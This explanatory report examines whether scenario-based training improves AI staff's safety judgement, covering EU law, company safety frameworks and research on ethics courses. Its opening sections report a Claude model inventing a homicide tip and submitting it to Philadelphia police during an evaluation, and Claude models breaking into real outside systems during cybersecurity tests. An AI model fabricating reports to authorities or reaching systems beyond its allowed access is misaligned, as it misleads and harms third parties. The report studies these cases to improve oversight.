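# Does scenario-based training improve safety judgement among AI developers and deployers?

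## Safety judgement, scenario-based training and what counts as success

Scenario-based training puts people in a realistic situation, has them decide or act, and then gives them feedback. Airlines and hospitals have long used it to prepare staff for emergencies. In artificial intelligence (AI), it is meant to improve the safety judgement of people who build AI systems or use them at work. Safety judgement means noticing that a situation may cause harm, weighing that harm correctly, and choosing and carrying out a proportionate response. A course can improve some of these abilities but not others, so a claim that training "works" depends on which abilities were measured and in what setting.

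An incident on 18 July 2026 illustrates the distinction. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic was running an automated evaluation (a test of how a model behaves) in which the model had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. One of those pages had a police tip form. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit filling in forms, according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description"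 in the area (the page contained no description), left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

The tip itself did little damage. It ended up in the site's records as spam, and no investigator received it. The police called the delay in warning them "unacceptable". According to Bot Mutiny's chronology, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the department on 7 October, though Anthropic's own note gives 8 October. Using the earlier date, the warning came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days.

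### Four places where judgement can fail

It would be easy to say that the people running this test showed poor judgement and should go on a course. But which course? The psychologist James Rest argued in the 1980s that moral behaviour has four components, and that a person can be good at one and bad at the next. Vanhée and Borit (2022), in *Ethical By Designer*, apply the model to people who design AI. They call the components moral sensitivity, moral judgement, moral motivation and moral action. In plainer words these are noticing, judging, intending and acting. (Rest had ethics in mind, and plenty of safety hazards involve no moral dilemma at all. The steps carry over well enough.)

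An engineer writing the instructions for a test like the one in July might fail to notice that a person receives what is submitted through a form on a random web page. Vanhée and Borit want noticing to become a habit, so that the words "training data" make a designer think of checking for bias before counting the network's layers. The equivalent habit here would be to see "live web page" and ask who receives whatever the model sends.

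The engineer might instead think of forms but assume that the worst outcome is junk messages in a company's contact inbox. In that case the engineer has noticed the hazard but underestimated how serious it is, because some forms go to the police.

An engineer can also get both of these right and still let the test run because it is due tonight, a colleague has run it many times without trouble, and management is waiting for the report. Rest's third component, intending, is the priority a person gives the duty over everything else they want.

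Finally, the engineer may be determined to stop the test but fail to do so. Perhaps nobody knows who has the authority to stop it, or the engineer raises the matter in a meeting, gets a brisk answer and drops it. Acting includes escalation, which means passing a concern to someone who can stop or change the work. Vanhée and Borit count both psychological resilience and practical skill as part of this component.

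The published accounts don't show which of these happened at Anthropic. An outsider would see the same missing line about forms in all four cases, but the remedies have little in common. A course on spotting hazards, for example, does nothing for someone who spotted the hazard and lost the argument.

The delay is easier to classify because most of it was a failure to notice, though judgement probably contributed. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, describes how the company found its cases. A review of transcripts (the logs of what a model did) began in July, but it concentrated on cybersecurity tests, where the model should have had no internet access. Reviewers later widened it to other tests, where they looked for severe incidents before mild ones. That order is defensible, but it reflects a judgement about what matters most, and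 it probably helped to keep a mild incident undetected for longer.

The last nine days raise a different question, which is whether the technical review should have come before the call to the police. Anthropic said that it informed the police as soon as the review was complete, so somebody either chose that order or let it happen by default. The police evidently weighed this differently from the company, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. Both views are reasonable, since there was little harm but a police force still wants to know quickly when its tip line contains a fabrication. Anyone who trains people to weigh hazards "correctly" has to write down beforehand what a good response would be, and should expect some argument about it.

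Other incidents at the same company look similar. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip arrived in April 2026, though Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

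In another case, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident was found in August while staff were assembling material to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

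Public incident reports tend to under-represent failures of intending and acting. A report exists because somebody eventually noticed something, whereas a person who saw a hazard, weighed it correctly and kept quiet leaves much less of a trace. This calls for some caution in concluding from these reports that AI companies are weakest at noticing and that training should start there.

### Developers, deployers and their decisions

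A developer is a person or organisation that builds or trains AI systems. EU law uses "provider" for the organisation that puts a system on the market. A deployer is an organisation, including its staff, that uses an AI system in its own work. One company can be both. Anthropic was both in July, because it had built the model and was using it to run its own tests.

Developers decide what a model may do and what it can access. They choose when to test with live internet access, which safeguards to switch off for a test, whether to stop when a result looks strange, whether to release the model, and whom to tell when something goes wrong. The consequences often fall on strangers, such as the staff of a police department who had never heard of the test.

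Deployers mostly decide whether to rely on a system's output. In 2025 a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, which was defending Anthropic in a copyright case, admitted that an expert report in the case contained a faulty citation from Claude. Fortune (2025) reported that the link, volume, page numbers and year were correct, but the author and title were false. Someone who clicked the link to check that the source existed would have been reassured. This error illustrates the hazard for deployers, who receive fluent, nearly correct output in the middle of other work and have to decide how much to check, when to override the system, and when to stop using it for a task.

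A scenario that suits one group may therefore not suit the other. For example, a lawyer gains little from rehearsing how to shut down an evaluation, and an evaluation engineer needs to practise more than checking citations.

### The formats of scenario-based training

The formats run from an hour's conversation to a working replica of the job.

| Format | What happens | What it lets people practise |
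|---|---|---|
| Case discussion | A group reads about an incident and argues over what the people in it should have done | Recognising kinds of hazard and giving reasons for a decision |
| Role-play | Participants take parts, such as an engineer with a worry and a manager with a deadline | Raising a concern, and receiving one, face to face |
| Serious game | Players compete or cooperate under rules, roles and consequences that a designer built to teach | Making trade-offs over and over and living with the results |
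| Tabletop exercise | A team talks through its response while a facilitator reveals an unfolding incident | Dividing up the work, deciding whom to tell, finding holes in a plan |
| Drill | Staff carry out the response with their real tools and channels | Stopping the system and reaching the right person |
| Simulator | Participants operate an imitation of their system that reacts to what they do | Noticing and acting in real time, with other work going on |

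Tabletop exercises and drills differ more than they appear to. In a tabletop exercise, somebody can say "we'd halt the run and ring the police department", and everyone agrees. In a drill, somebody has to find the control that halts the run, find out whether they have permission to use it, and look up the number.

Case discussions have a related weakness. Participants know that the case contains a hazard, because cases are chosen because something went wrong, so they don't have to do the hardest part of noticing it, which is suspecting that it is there. A simulator can hide the hazard in an hour of routine work, but it costs far more to build. Experiments are needed to determine whether the added realism justifies the expense.

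Each of these formats usually ends with a debrief, a structured review of what people did, why they did it and what they should change. Participants get much of their feedback in the debrief, and without it they may leave having practised a mistake.

### Four levels of success

Donald Kirkpatrick, an American scholar of workplace training, proposed in 1959 that evaluators look at four levels of outcome. Suppose a company runs a half-day exercise for staff who set up tests of web-browsing models.

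1. **Reaction** is what participants think of the training. They call the exercise realistic and would recommend it to a colleague.
2. **Learning** is what they know or can do when it ends. Given a set of draft instructions for a model, they spot that nobody has ruled out submitting forms.
3. **Behaviour** is what they do back at work. Two months later, their own instructions restrict form submissions, and they escalate when a log looks odd.
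4. **Results** are what changes for the organisation and the people it affects. Fewer stray submissions reach outside websites, and the company finds the remaining ones in days.

Training can succeed at one level and fail at the next. People can enjoy a lively session with good actors and learn nothing from it, while a hard session that exposes their mistakes may teach them more and get worse ratings. Learning can also be narrower than a test score suggests. If people get better at noticing ethical issues, that isn't evidence that they have more courage to act on them. Vanhée and Borit point to tests that measure different components of Rest's model. The Dental Sensitivity Test checks whether someone recognises an ethical issue hidden in a dentist's ordinary problems, while the Defining Issues Test measures moral judgement. Vanhée and Borit knew of only two instruments that covered all four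 components, one for dental education and one for veterinary students.

Learning changes behaviour only if people use at work what they learned in training, which is called transfer. People taking an exam know to look for a problem, but in ordinary work they have to notice it unprompted. Transfer also varies in how far the new situation is from the training. An engineer who trained on web forms and later restricts web forms has transferred the lesson a short way. One who also asks about a model that can send calendar invitations has transferred it further, and this kind of transfer matters most when systems change every few months. Vanhée and Borit, who advocate such teaching, concede that it cannot guarantee that people will show their skill in the field.

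Good behaviour may not produce visible results, because serious incidents are rare and depend on many things besides the conduct of the staff who took the course. Likewise, a mild result doesn't show that people behaved well. In Philadelphia, the false tip went no further than the spam records, but that isn't evidence that the test was set up well. Judging results also requires knowing how often incidents occur relative to the number of test runs. Rijo points out that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred, so an outsider could not work out whether the rate is rising or falling.

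Evidence gets harder to collect at each level. An employer with a legal duty to train its staff can produce attendance sheets and satisfaction scores within a day. To learn about behaviour, it has to examine real work, for example by planting a harmless artificial hazard and seeing who responds. It also has to count false alarms (escalations or rejections where nothing was wrong), because someone who halts every test will never miss a hazard but hasn't shown that they can respond proportionately.

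### Whether the training made the difference

If stray submissions fall after the exercise, the fall could have another cause. In October 2026 Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tooling that blocked the cases it had described. If it had also trained its evaluation staff that month, incidents would have dropped sharply and the training would have looked effective even if staff had learned nothing from it.

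Random assignment helps separate the effect of training from the effect of new rules introduced at the same time. Chance decides who takes the training now and who takes it later or takes a different course, while both groups work under the same rules. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the training or from chance, and chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would be misleading, because people who sign up for a safety exercise were probably more careful to begin with. Within a company, it often makes sense to randomise whole teams, because trained engineers talk to their untrained colleagues.

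The size of the difference needs a common scale, because one study may score people out of 20 and another out of 100. The usual choice is the effect size *d*:

*d* = (average of the trained group − average of the untrained group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If untrained staff average 60 points on a hazard-spotting test, trained staff average 65 and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person then outscores about 69% of the untrained, compared with 50% if training had no effect. The figure is 58% at *d* = 0.2 and 79% at *d* = 0.8.

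At *d* = 0.5, a trained person has about a 64% chance of beating an untrained one. People often misread the 69% as this chance, which is lower because trained people vary too and some still do badly.

Most staff can still miss a hazard after training with a respectable *d*. Suppose a hazard is so well hidden that only people who score 70 or more on the test above would spot it. About 16% of untrained staff score that high, and about 31% do after training with a *d* of 0.5. The training nearly doubles the share who would catch the hazard, but more than two-thirds would still miss it.

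## What the law and AI companies now require of staff training

Since 2 February 2025, EU law has required organisations that build or use AI to take steps to improve their staff's understanding of it. The law has never expressly required them to check whether those steps worked, and since 27 July 2026 it no longer mentions a level of understanding that staff should reach.

### The AI literacy duty before and after July 2026

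The original version of Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI systems for them, such as contractors. The measures had to reflect what those people already knew, where they would use the system and on whom, so a hospital and a marketing agency were expected to provide different training.

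*AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the term's legal definition as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can do. This definition covers much of noticing and judging but little of intending and acting.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, replaced Article 4. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still take the same factors into account as before.

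The old wording wasn't a guarantee either. A company that had tried hard and failed could point to "to their best extent". But "a sufficient level" gave a regulator an obvious follow-up, namely how the company knew that its staff had reached it, and an honest answer needed some sort of test. That is Kirkpatrick's second level, learning. Under the new wording a company can answer by producing the course. (A lawyer might argue that a useless course doesn't "support" anything. Somebody would then have to show that it was useless, and nobody has to collect the data.)

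In the recitals, where legislators give their reasons, the European Union explains that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of provider and deployer and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. This is persuasive for a five-person firm that drafts its invoices with a chatbot, but much less so for a company that trains the world's most capable models. The new Article 4 applies the same wording to both. Legislators could have relaxed the duty for small firms only. They did something similar elsewhere in the same regulation by letting smaller companies file simplified technical documentation.

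The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The examples may matter more than the article, since compliance departments will tend to copy whatever the Commission presents as acceptable. If the examples consist of slides and an attendance list, most staff will probably be trained that way.

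Enforcement powers, however, have expanded. Article 4 isn't on the Act's main list of breaches that carry fines, which left penalties to the member states. The new regulation lets the AI Office, a part of the Commission, fine companies under its direct supervision for infringing any applicable provision, listed or not. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this group includes companies whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models. The developers of the best-known chatbots therefore appear to face a possible EU-level fine for breaching Article 4, although the article has become very hard to breach.

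### Trained people to oversee high-risk systems

Article 26(2) of the Act is more demanding. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must give them the support they need. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

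The law lists competence separately from training, so a certificate of attendance shouldn't be enough. Authority matters at least as much, because a well-trained overseer who can't override the system doesn't meet the requirement. The law therefore covers part of an overseer's ability to act, as well as their knowledge.

Article 14, which deals with the design of these systems, is a fair guide to what the training should cover. Providers have to build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence shows it is wrong. A trainer could build a scenario around each of these abilities. The Act doesn't specify how a deployer should check that overseers have them, although the Commission has to write guidelines that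 cover Article 26.

No deployer has to comply yet. The 2026 regulation moved the compliance date for uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028.

Even then, many systems will fall outside the duty. The rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that bought a credit-scoring system in 2026 and keeps using it without such a change might never have to assign a trained person to oversee it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

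### The EU code, California and the US Justice Department

Developers of the largest general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary EU code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a way of showing compliance with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The chapter's suggested signs of such a culture include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys in which staff say that they understand the framework and are comfortable raising concerns. A company learns more from such a survey than from an attendance sheet, but people who say they would speak up may not do so. A company could also show all these signs without its staff having rehearsed any scenarios.

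California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic, which supported the law, lists its central elements as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a published framework for managing catastrophic risk. Training is not on that list, and companies keep considerable freedom in how they carry out their safety measures.

The reporting rule gives companies some reason to train staff. Anthropic describes a 15-day limit for telling the state about a critical safety incident, and staff must recognise an incident before they can report it. But the 15 days start only at discovery, so a company doesn't miss the deadline while an incident goes unnoticed. The false tip in Philadelphia was far too mild to count as critical, but Anthropic didn't know about it for 72 days, and under this rule none of those days would have counted towards the limit.

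American prosecutors ask the most searching questions about training. The US Justice Department publishes guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, for prosecutors who are deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. Prosecutors who follow it ask how the company measured the effectiveness of its training, whether it tested employees, and what it did about those who failed. They also ask whether the company evaluated the training's effect on employees' behaviour (Kirkpatrick's third level) or on its operations (perhaps the fourth). Since 2024 the guidance has included a question about how a company trains employees to use new technologies such as AI.

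Prosecutors ask a company these questions only once they suspect it of a crime, and the guidance doesn't prescribe a method for answering them. A company might have to rely on a manager's impression that people are more careful. But it can't gather two years of behavioural data in the week after a subpoena arrives, so a company that takes the guidance seriously has a reason to start collecting early. Article 4 now gives it no comparable reason to do so.

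### Exercises that OpenAI and Anthropic promised

Two of the leading AI developers once went further than any of these laws and promised to rehearse emergencies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, committed the company to safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel on catastrophic risk, would call for them. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for foreseeable emergencies and help the company work out how its responses would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". Responding under those pressures is worth rehearsing, and courses easily leave it out. The commitment was a little weaker than it looks, because the group's chair would only make a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership would decide.

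The same document ends with two worked examples, which show why drills were needed, because everything in them goes smoothly. In one, staff find a better way of prompting a model and forecast that its successor will reach a "critical" level of hacking ability within six months. The advisory group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees to hold back training until safeguards are in place, and the board does not overrule them. A useful drill would include someone who disagrees, preferably someone with a launch date to meet.

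The internal governance section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 no longer mentions drills. It covers decision-making, transparency towards employees and reports of non-compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to meet its obligations in California and the EU, contains no commitment to drills or exercises either. It describes an incident response plan, in which teams investigate and contain incidents and may hold a retrospective "if needed". It mentions "regular training" for employees and contractors only among the measures against insider threats. OpenAI expects to detect some incidents when employees escalate them, so the plan depends partly on a skill that employees get no chance to practise under the framework.

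Anthropic's commitment lasted longer. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would write procedures for three kinds of incident and run exercises to make sure it was ready for them:

- a pause in training because a model had reached a dangerous level of capability
- a security incident involving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
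- a severe jailbreak, meaning a way round a model's safeguards, or another serious vulnerability in a model already in use

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised procedures for incident scenarios. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains no commitment to exercises, drills or staff training. Anthropic (2026) states on its policy page that it rewrote the whole document in February 2026, which is probably when it removed the clause.

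Both the old and the new policy provide for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. While the exercises were in the policy, a reviewer could reasonably ask when the last one took place. Now that Anthropic has removed them, a reviewer working from version 3.4 has no such commitment to check.

Both companies may still be rehearsing. Anthropic states that its policy isn't meant to be comprehensive, and it covers its response to safety incidents in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has a section on incident response. Companies also run many exercises that they never mention in public. But neither company now publicly promises to rehearse, so outsiders have lost an easy way to hold them to it.

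The penalties in SB 53 can't explain why the promises of yearly drills disappeared. Drills were already missing from OpenAI's governance section in April 2025, months before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic keeps its scaling policy separate from the framework it uses to comply. But the penalties may well discourage developers from restoring those voluntary promises, since a developer can be fined for breaking the commitments in its published framework.

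The old scenarios were plausible. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) on hold. In a pause like that, somebody has to decide which jobs count as paused, who tells the teams, and what would allow work to resume. An exercise can reveal that two managers have different answers before a real pause happens.

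However, the three scenarios covered only catastrophic risks, and none resembled a model sending an invented tip to a police department. Rehearsing them might have made staff quicker to call the police in October, but it probably wouldn't have made anyone think about web forms in July.

### What companies publish about training

Companies are more open about attendance. In its 2024 report on responsible AI, Microsoft said that 99% of employees had completed its annual conduct course for 2023, which included a module on responsible AI.

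This completion rate doesn't measure even the first of Kirkpatrick's levels, which is what employees thought of the module. It has some value, because a course can't help people who never take it, and a rate of 40% would have been a warning. But a rate of 99% is equally consistent with an excellent course and with one that people click through without paying attention.

Companies can be more candid than this. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short of its own scaling policy, including a round of model evaluations that it finished three days late. An equally candid report on an exercise would include the date, the scenario, how many minutes it took to reach someone who could stop the run, and anything the company changed as a result.

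## Ethics and compliance courses: effects on knowledge and on conduct

Universities, funders and professional bodies have taught ethics for decades, so researchers know far more about these courses than about any training designed for AI staff. People generally score better on tests after an ethics course, especially on tests of knowledge. Only a few studies have tracked how people behaved afterwards, and the results are mixed.

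Most of the evidence comes from courses in the responsible conduct of research, which cover topics such as authorship, the treatment of human subjects and data handling. In the US, this training became compulsory for many grant holders in the early 1990s, after serious cases of misconduct. Scientists are a fair comparison for AI developers because both work under deadlines and do technical work that few outsiders can check.

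### Better scores, above all for knowledge

A 2017 meta-analysis by Logan Watts and colleagues pooled the results of 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences, covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants. Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, give its average effects as *d* = 0.78 for knowledge, 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgement. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after a course would score higher on knowledge than about 78% of participants did before it, and higher on moral judgement than about 60% did.

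Many of the underlying studies compared people only with their own earlier scores, and scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with learning. People taking a test for the second time know what kind of question to expect, teachers know what is on the test, and weaker students may drop out before the second sitting. A control group that takes both tests without the course would reveal much of this. Katsarov and colleagues checked their own collection of studies for bias and found that those without a control group may overestimate effects, particularly on knowledge. Watts's largest figure, the one for knowledge, therefore needs the most discounting.

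Katsarov and colleagues criticised the earlier work for a different reason, which was that it had combined all types of outcome. Watts and colleagues had found a larger average effect for courses under 8 hours (0.61) than for courses of 16 hours or more (0.39). This may be because short courses are more likely to test facts, which are easy to teach, while long courses test reasoning, which takes time to develop.

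So Katsarov and colleagues took 75 effect sizes from 30 studies and sorted them by what each had measured.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Number of effects | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules, concepts and procedures | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.79 | 28 | 1,086 |
| Noticing ethical problems | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.64 | 13 | 407 |
| Judgement | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 23 | 803 |
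| Attitudes | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 | 6 | 184 |
| "Behaviour" | 0.69 | 0.36 to 1.03 | 5 | 121 |

(The effects are a version of *d* with a correction for small samples. For judgement, Katsarov and colleagues estimate that allowing for missing studies would lower the average to 0.33.)

The result in the last row appears to be the most encouraging in the table, but it is based on only 121 people. The category also includes what people planned to do, how much moral courage they reported, and how confident they were in their ability to act, which may well predict conduct but don't measure it directly.

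The judgement row also needs careful interpretation. People taking this kind of test justify a decision in a dilemma, and they score more points for appealing to principles, such as preventing harm, than for appealing to self-interest or the law. That makes sense for measuring mature moral reasoning, but it's a bit odd for safety. An engineer who stops a risky test because the company's rules require it would score lower than one who stops it after reasoning from first principles.

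A more basic doubt is whether the tests measure what their designers intended. Van Loon, Crean and colleagues (2026), in *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?*, reviewed 162 articles and found 15 measures that dealt with research practice and had some evidence of reliability or validity. They rated that evidence as strong for only three. Most published evaluations had used no such measure. A rise in scores on a quiz written for the course might reflect either better judgement or familiarity with the teacher's vocabulary.

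### Working through a dilemma in person

Katsarov and colleagues' comparison of teaching styles is the most useful part of their analysis for scenario-based training. They called a course "deliberative" if participants worked on concrete ethical problems but left out the psychological and emotional side, and "practical" if participants dealt with that side too. Practical courses typically also had participants imagine what they themselves would do. For the false tip in Philadelphia, a deliberative session might ask whether the engineer should have ruled out web forms, while a practical one might ask participants what they would say at six in the evening, with the report due and a colleague assuring them that the test has always been fine.

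Practical courses had an average effect of 0.63 on judgement, compared with 0.13 for deliberative courses, which is small enough to be consistent with no effect. The average effects on knowledge were 1.01 and 0.48, respectively. Courses that used role-play averaged 0.62 for judgement, compared with 0.33 for those that used case discussion. Katsarov and colleagues note that many people still regard deliberative case discussion as the "gold standard" of ethics education, and they consider its weak effect probably their most important result.

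The comparison between practical and deliberative courses supports putting people in the situation rather than having them discuss it from a distance, but with two caveats. First, the comparison is between studies, so the two kinds of course also had different teachers, students and tests. Second, the researchers tried hundreds of statistical models and kept the best ones. Their preferred model for judgement explains 98% of the variation between courses, but a very good fit is easy to get when so many models are tried on only 23 effect sizes.

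The averages by number of teaching methods suggest that some of this is noise. Courses with one to three methods had an average effect on judgement of 0.74, courses with four to six had 0.07, and courses with seven to nine had 0.60. There is no obvious reason why courses with four to six methods should be so much less effective than courses with fewer or more. The averages for course length are just as strange. Courses under five hours averaged 0.85 on judgement, from only three effects, while courses of 20 hours or more averaged 0.20. Short courses therefore still do better when judgement is considered alone, so the mixing of outcomes can't fully explain what Watts and colleagues found.

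Company training is usually compulsory and usually begins with the company's rules, so findings on how courses teach guidelines are relevant to it. Courses in which people applied ethical guidelines taught more knowledge than courses that covered them superficially (0.81 against 0.43), but applying guidelines brought no gain in judgement. Katsarov and colleagues suggest that people may resist conclusions they haven't reached themselves, or may put less effort into a problem when they're given the answer. They suggest looking for better ways to introduce the rules, such as applying them to cases too complicated for the rules to settle.

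Compulsory courses improved knowledge less than voluntary ones, perhaps because volunteers are keener. But compulsory courses had the higher average on attitudes, noticing and "behaviour" combined (0.59 against 0.39). Compulsory training may therefore still work for employers who have to train everybody, though the evidence is thin.

### What survives stricter standards

Marusic, Wager and colleagues (2016) reviewed an overlapping field and were far less impressed. Their review, *Interventions to prevent misconduct and promote integrity in research and publication*, was for Cochrane, an organisation known for strict reviews of medical evidence. They excluded every study without a control group, which left 31 studies with 9,571 participants. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials, and the reviewers judged most of these to have a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

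Marusic and colleagues concluded that the effects of training on research misconduct are uncertain. They found very low quality evidence of some effect on attitudes and of minimal or short-lived effects on knowledge. This seems to contradict both meta-analyses, which found clear gains in knowledge. The control groups probably explain part of the disagreement, since Katsarov and colleagues suspected that uncontrolled studies exaggerate gains in knowledge the most. The two reviews also covered different courses. Two-thirds of the Cochrane studies dealt with plagiarism, while Katsarov and colleagues left out studies that dealt only with plagiarism. Marusic and colleagues declined to calculate an average because the courses and tests had too little in common, which was probably wise.

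The Cochrane review found changes in conduct only in plagiarism. Active training generally reduced it, particularly when students did practical exercises or used software that compares their text with existing sources, but the results weren't consistent. Plagiarism is unusually easy to study because the evidence is in the essay itself. It isn't clear that the students' judgement improved, because a student who knows that software will check the essay has a good reason not to plagiarise even if the course taught nothing.

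Even without training, the design of the form a journal uses to record each author's contribution affected how truthfully authors filled it in. An AI company might get a similar benefit by adding a line to its test template for listing the outside people who could receive the model's output. This would cost less than a workshop, and engineers would see the line when they needed it.

Marusic and colleagues found no studies on the fabrication or falsification of data, the offences most people would want a course to prevent. Such conduct is hard to study partly because it is rare, or at least rarely admitted. They cite an estimate that about 2% of scientists admit to having fabricated, falsified or manipulated results. If 8 in every 1,000 people committed some offence in a year and a good course cut this to 6, a trial would need roughly 27,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting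 the difference. No AI developer could run that trial on its own staff, and the size required helps explain why researchers measure attitudes and quiz scores instead.

*A meta analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* covers 25 programmes and reports that they had minimal impact on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness.

### Students, advisers, police officers and office staff

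A course's effect on conduct is easier to study through everyday behaviour that leaves a record, but for a long time hardly any researchers did this. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, but Schwitzgebel thought the research too limited to support any conclusion.

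In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

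The size of the drop depends on which purchases are counted. In a blog post, *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021), Schwitzgebel reports that meat purchases fell from 28% to 25% when purchases of any size are included. Small purchases such as coffee or crisps contain no meat, so including them makes the drop smaller in percentage points. Proportionally, meat purchases fell by around an eighth or a ninth on either count. The receipts don't cover what students ate elsewhere, and some may have eaten meat at home instead. The researchers also gave out food vouchers as a second measure, but few students redeemed them and no effect was detectable.

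*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes a second experiment, with 730 students in three classes. All of them read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. Meat purchases fell again, from 30% to 23% of all purchases, while a comparison group that hadn't had the teaching showed no change. The evidence is somewhat weaker than in the first experiment because the receipts came from only 113 of the students and the comparison group came from outside the classes.

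Schwitzgebel and colleagues found no detectable difference in opinion between students who saw the video and those who only read the article and discussed it, although purchases may have fallen more among those who saw the video. If emotional involvement were essential, the video group should have changed their minds more. An article and a discussion are close to what Katsarov and colleagues would call a deliberative course, the kind that barely changed judgement scores, but here they seem to have been enough to change what people bought.

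In 2020, the economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues found a similar fall after a talk about how meat affects the climate and health. In a later follow-up, they found that it had lasted three years. So a single session can have a lasting effect on an ordinary habit, at least a personal one.

Professional misconduct is closer to workplace safety, and the best evidence on it comes from an exam. Americans who sell investments must pass the Series 66 exam, or an equivalent, to become investment advisers. In 2010 the weight of its questions on rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50% to make room for technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who passed different versions but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who passed the version with more weight on rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

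The study used records of nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers from 2007 to 2017, and studying rare misconduct requires a sample of that size. However, advisers weren't randomly assigned to an exam, so people who qualified before 2010 may differ from later entrants in ways that employer, place and year don't capture. Official records also omit misconduct that nobody caught. Both groups had studied some ethics, so the comparison is between more ethics study and less.

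MIT Sloan's announcement of the research, *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), points out that the pattern was similar for fraud, theft and deception. This is a good argument that the old exam changed people's values and didn't only teach them the rules. An adviser might break a record-keeping rule out of ignorance, but wouldn't need an exam to learn that forging a client's signature is wrong.

The least experienced advisers benefited most, while those who had already engaged in misconduct benefited little or not at all. The exam's content also mattered less at firms where misconduct was common. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, describes the exam as "priming" people, meaning that early exposure to the material prepares them to behave well later. This seems plausible, though newcomers may instead have had fewer habits to unlearn. Either way, a company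 with a bad culture can't expect much from a course for its experienced staff.

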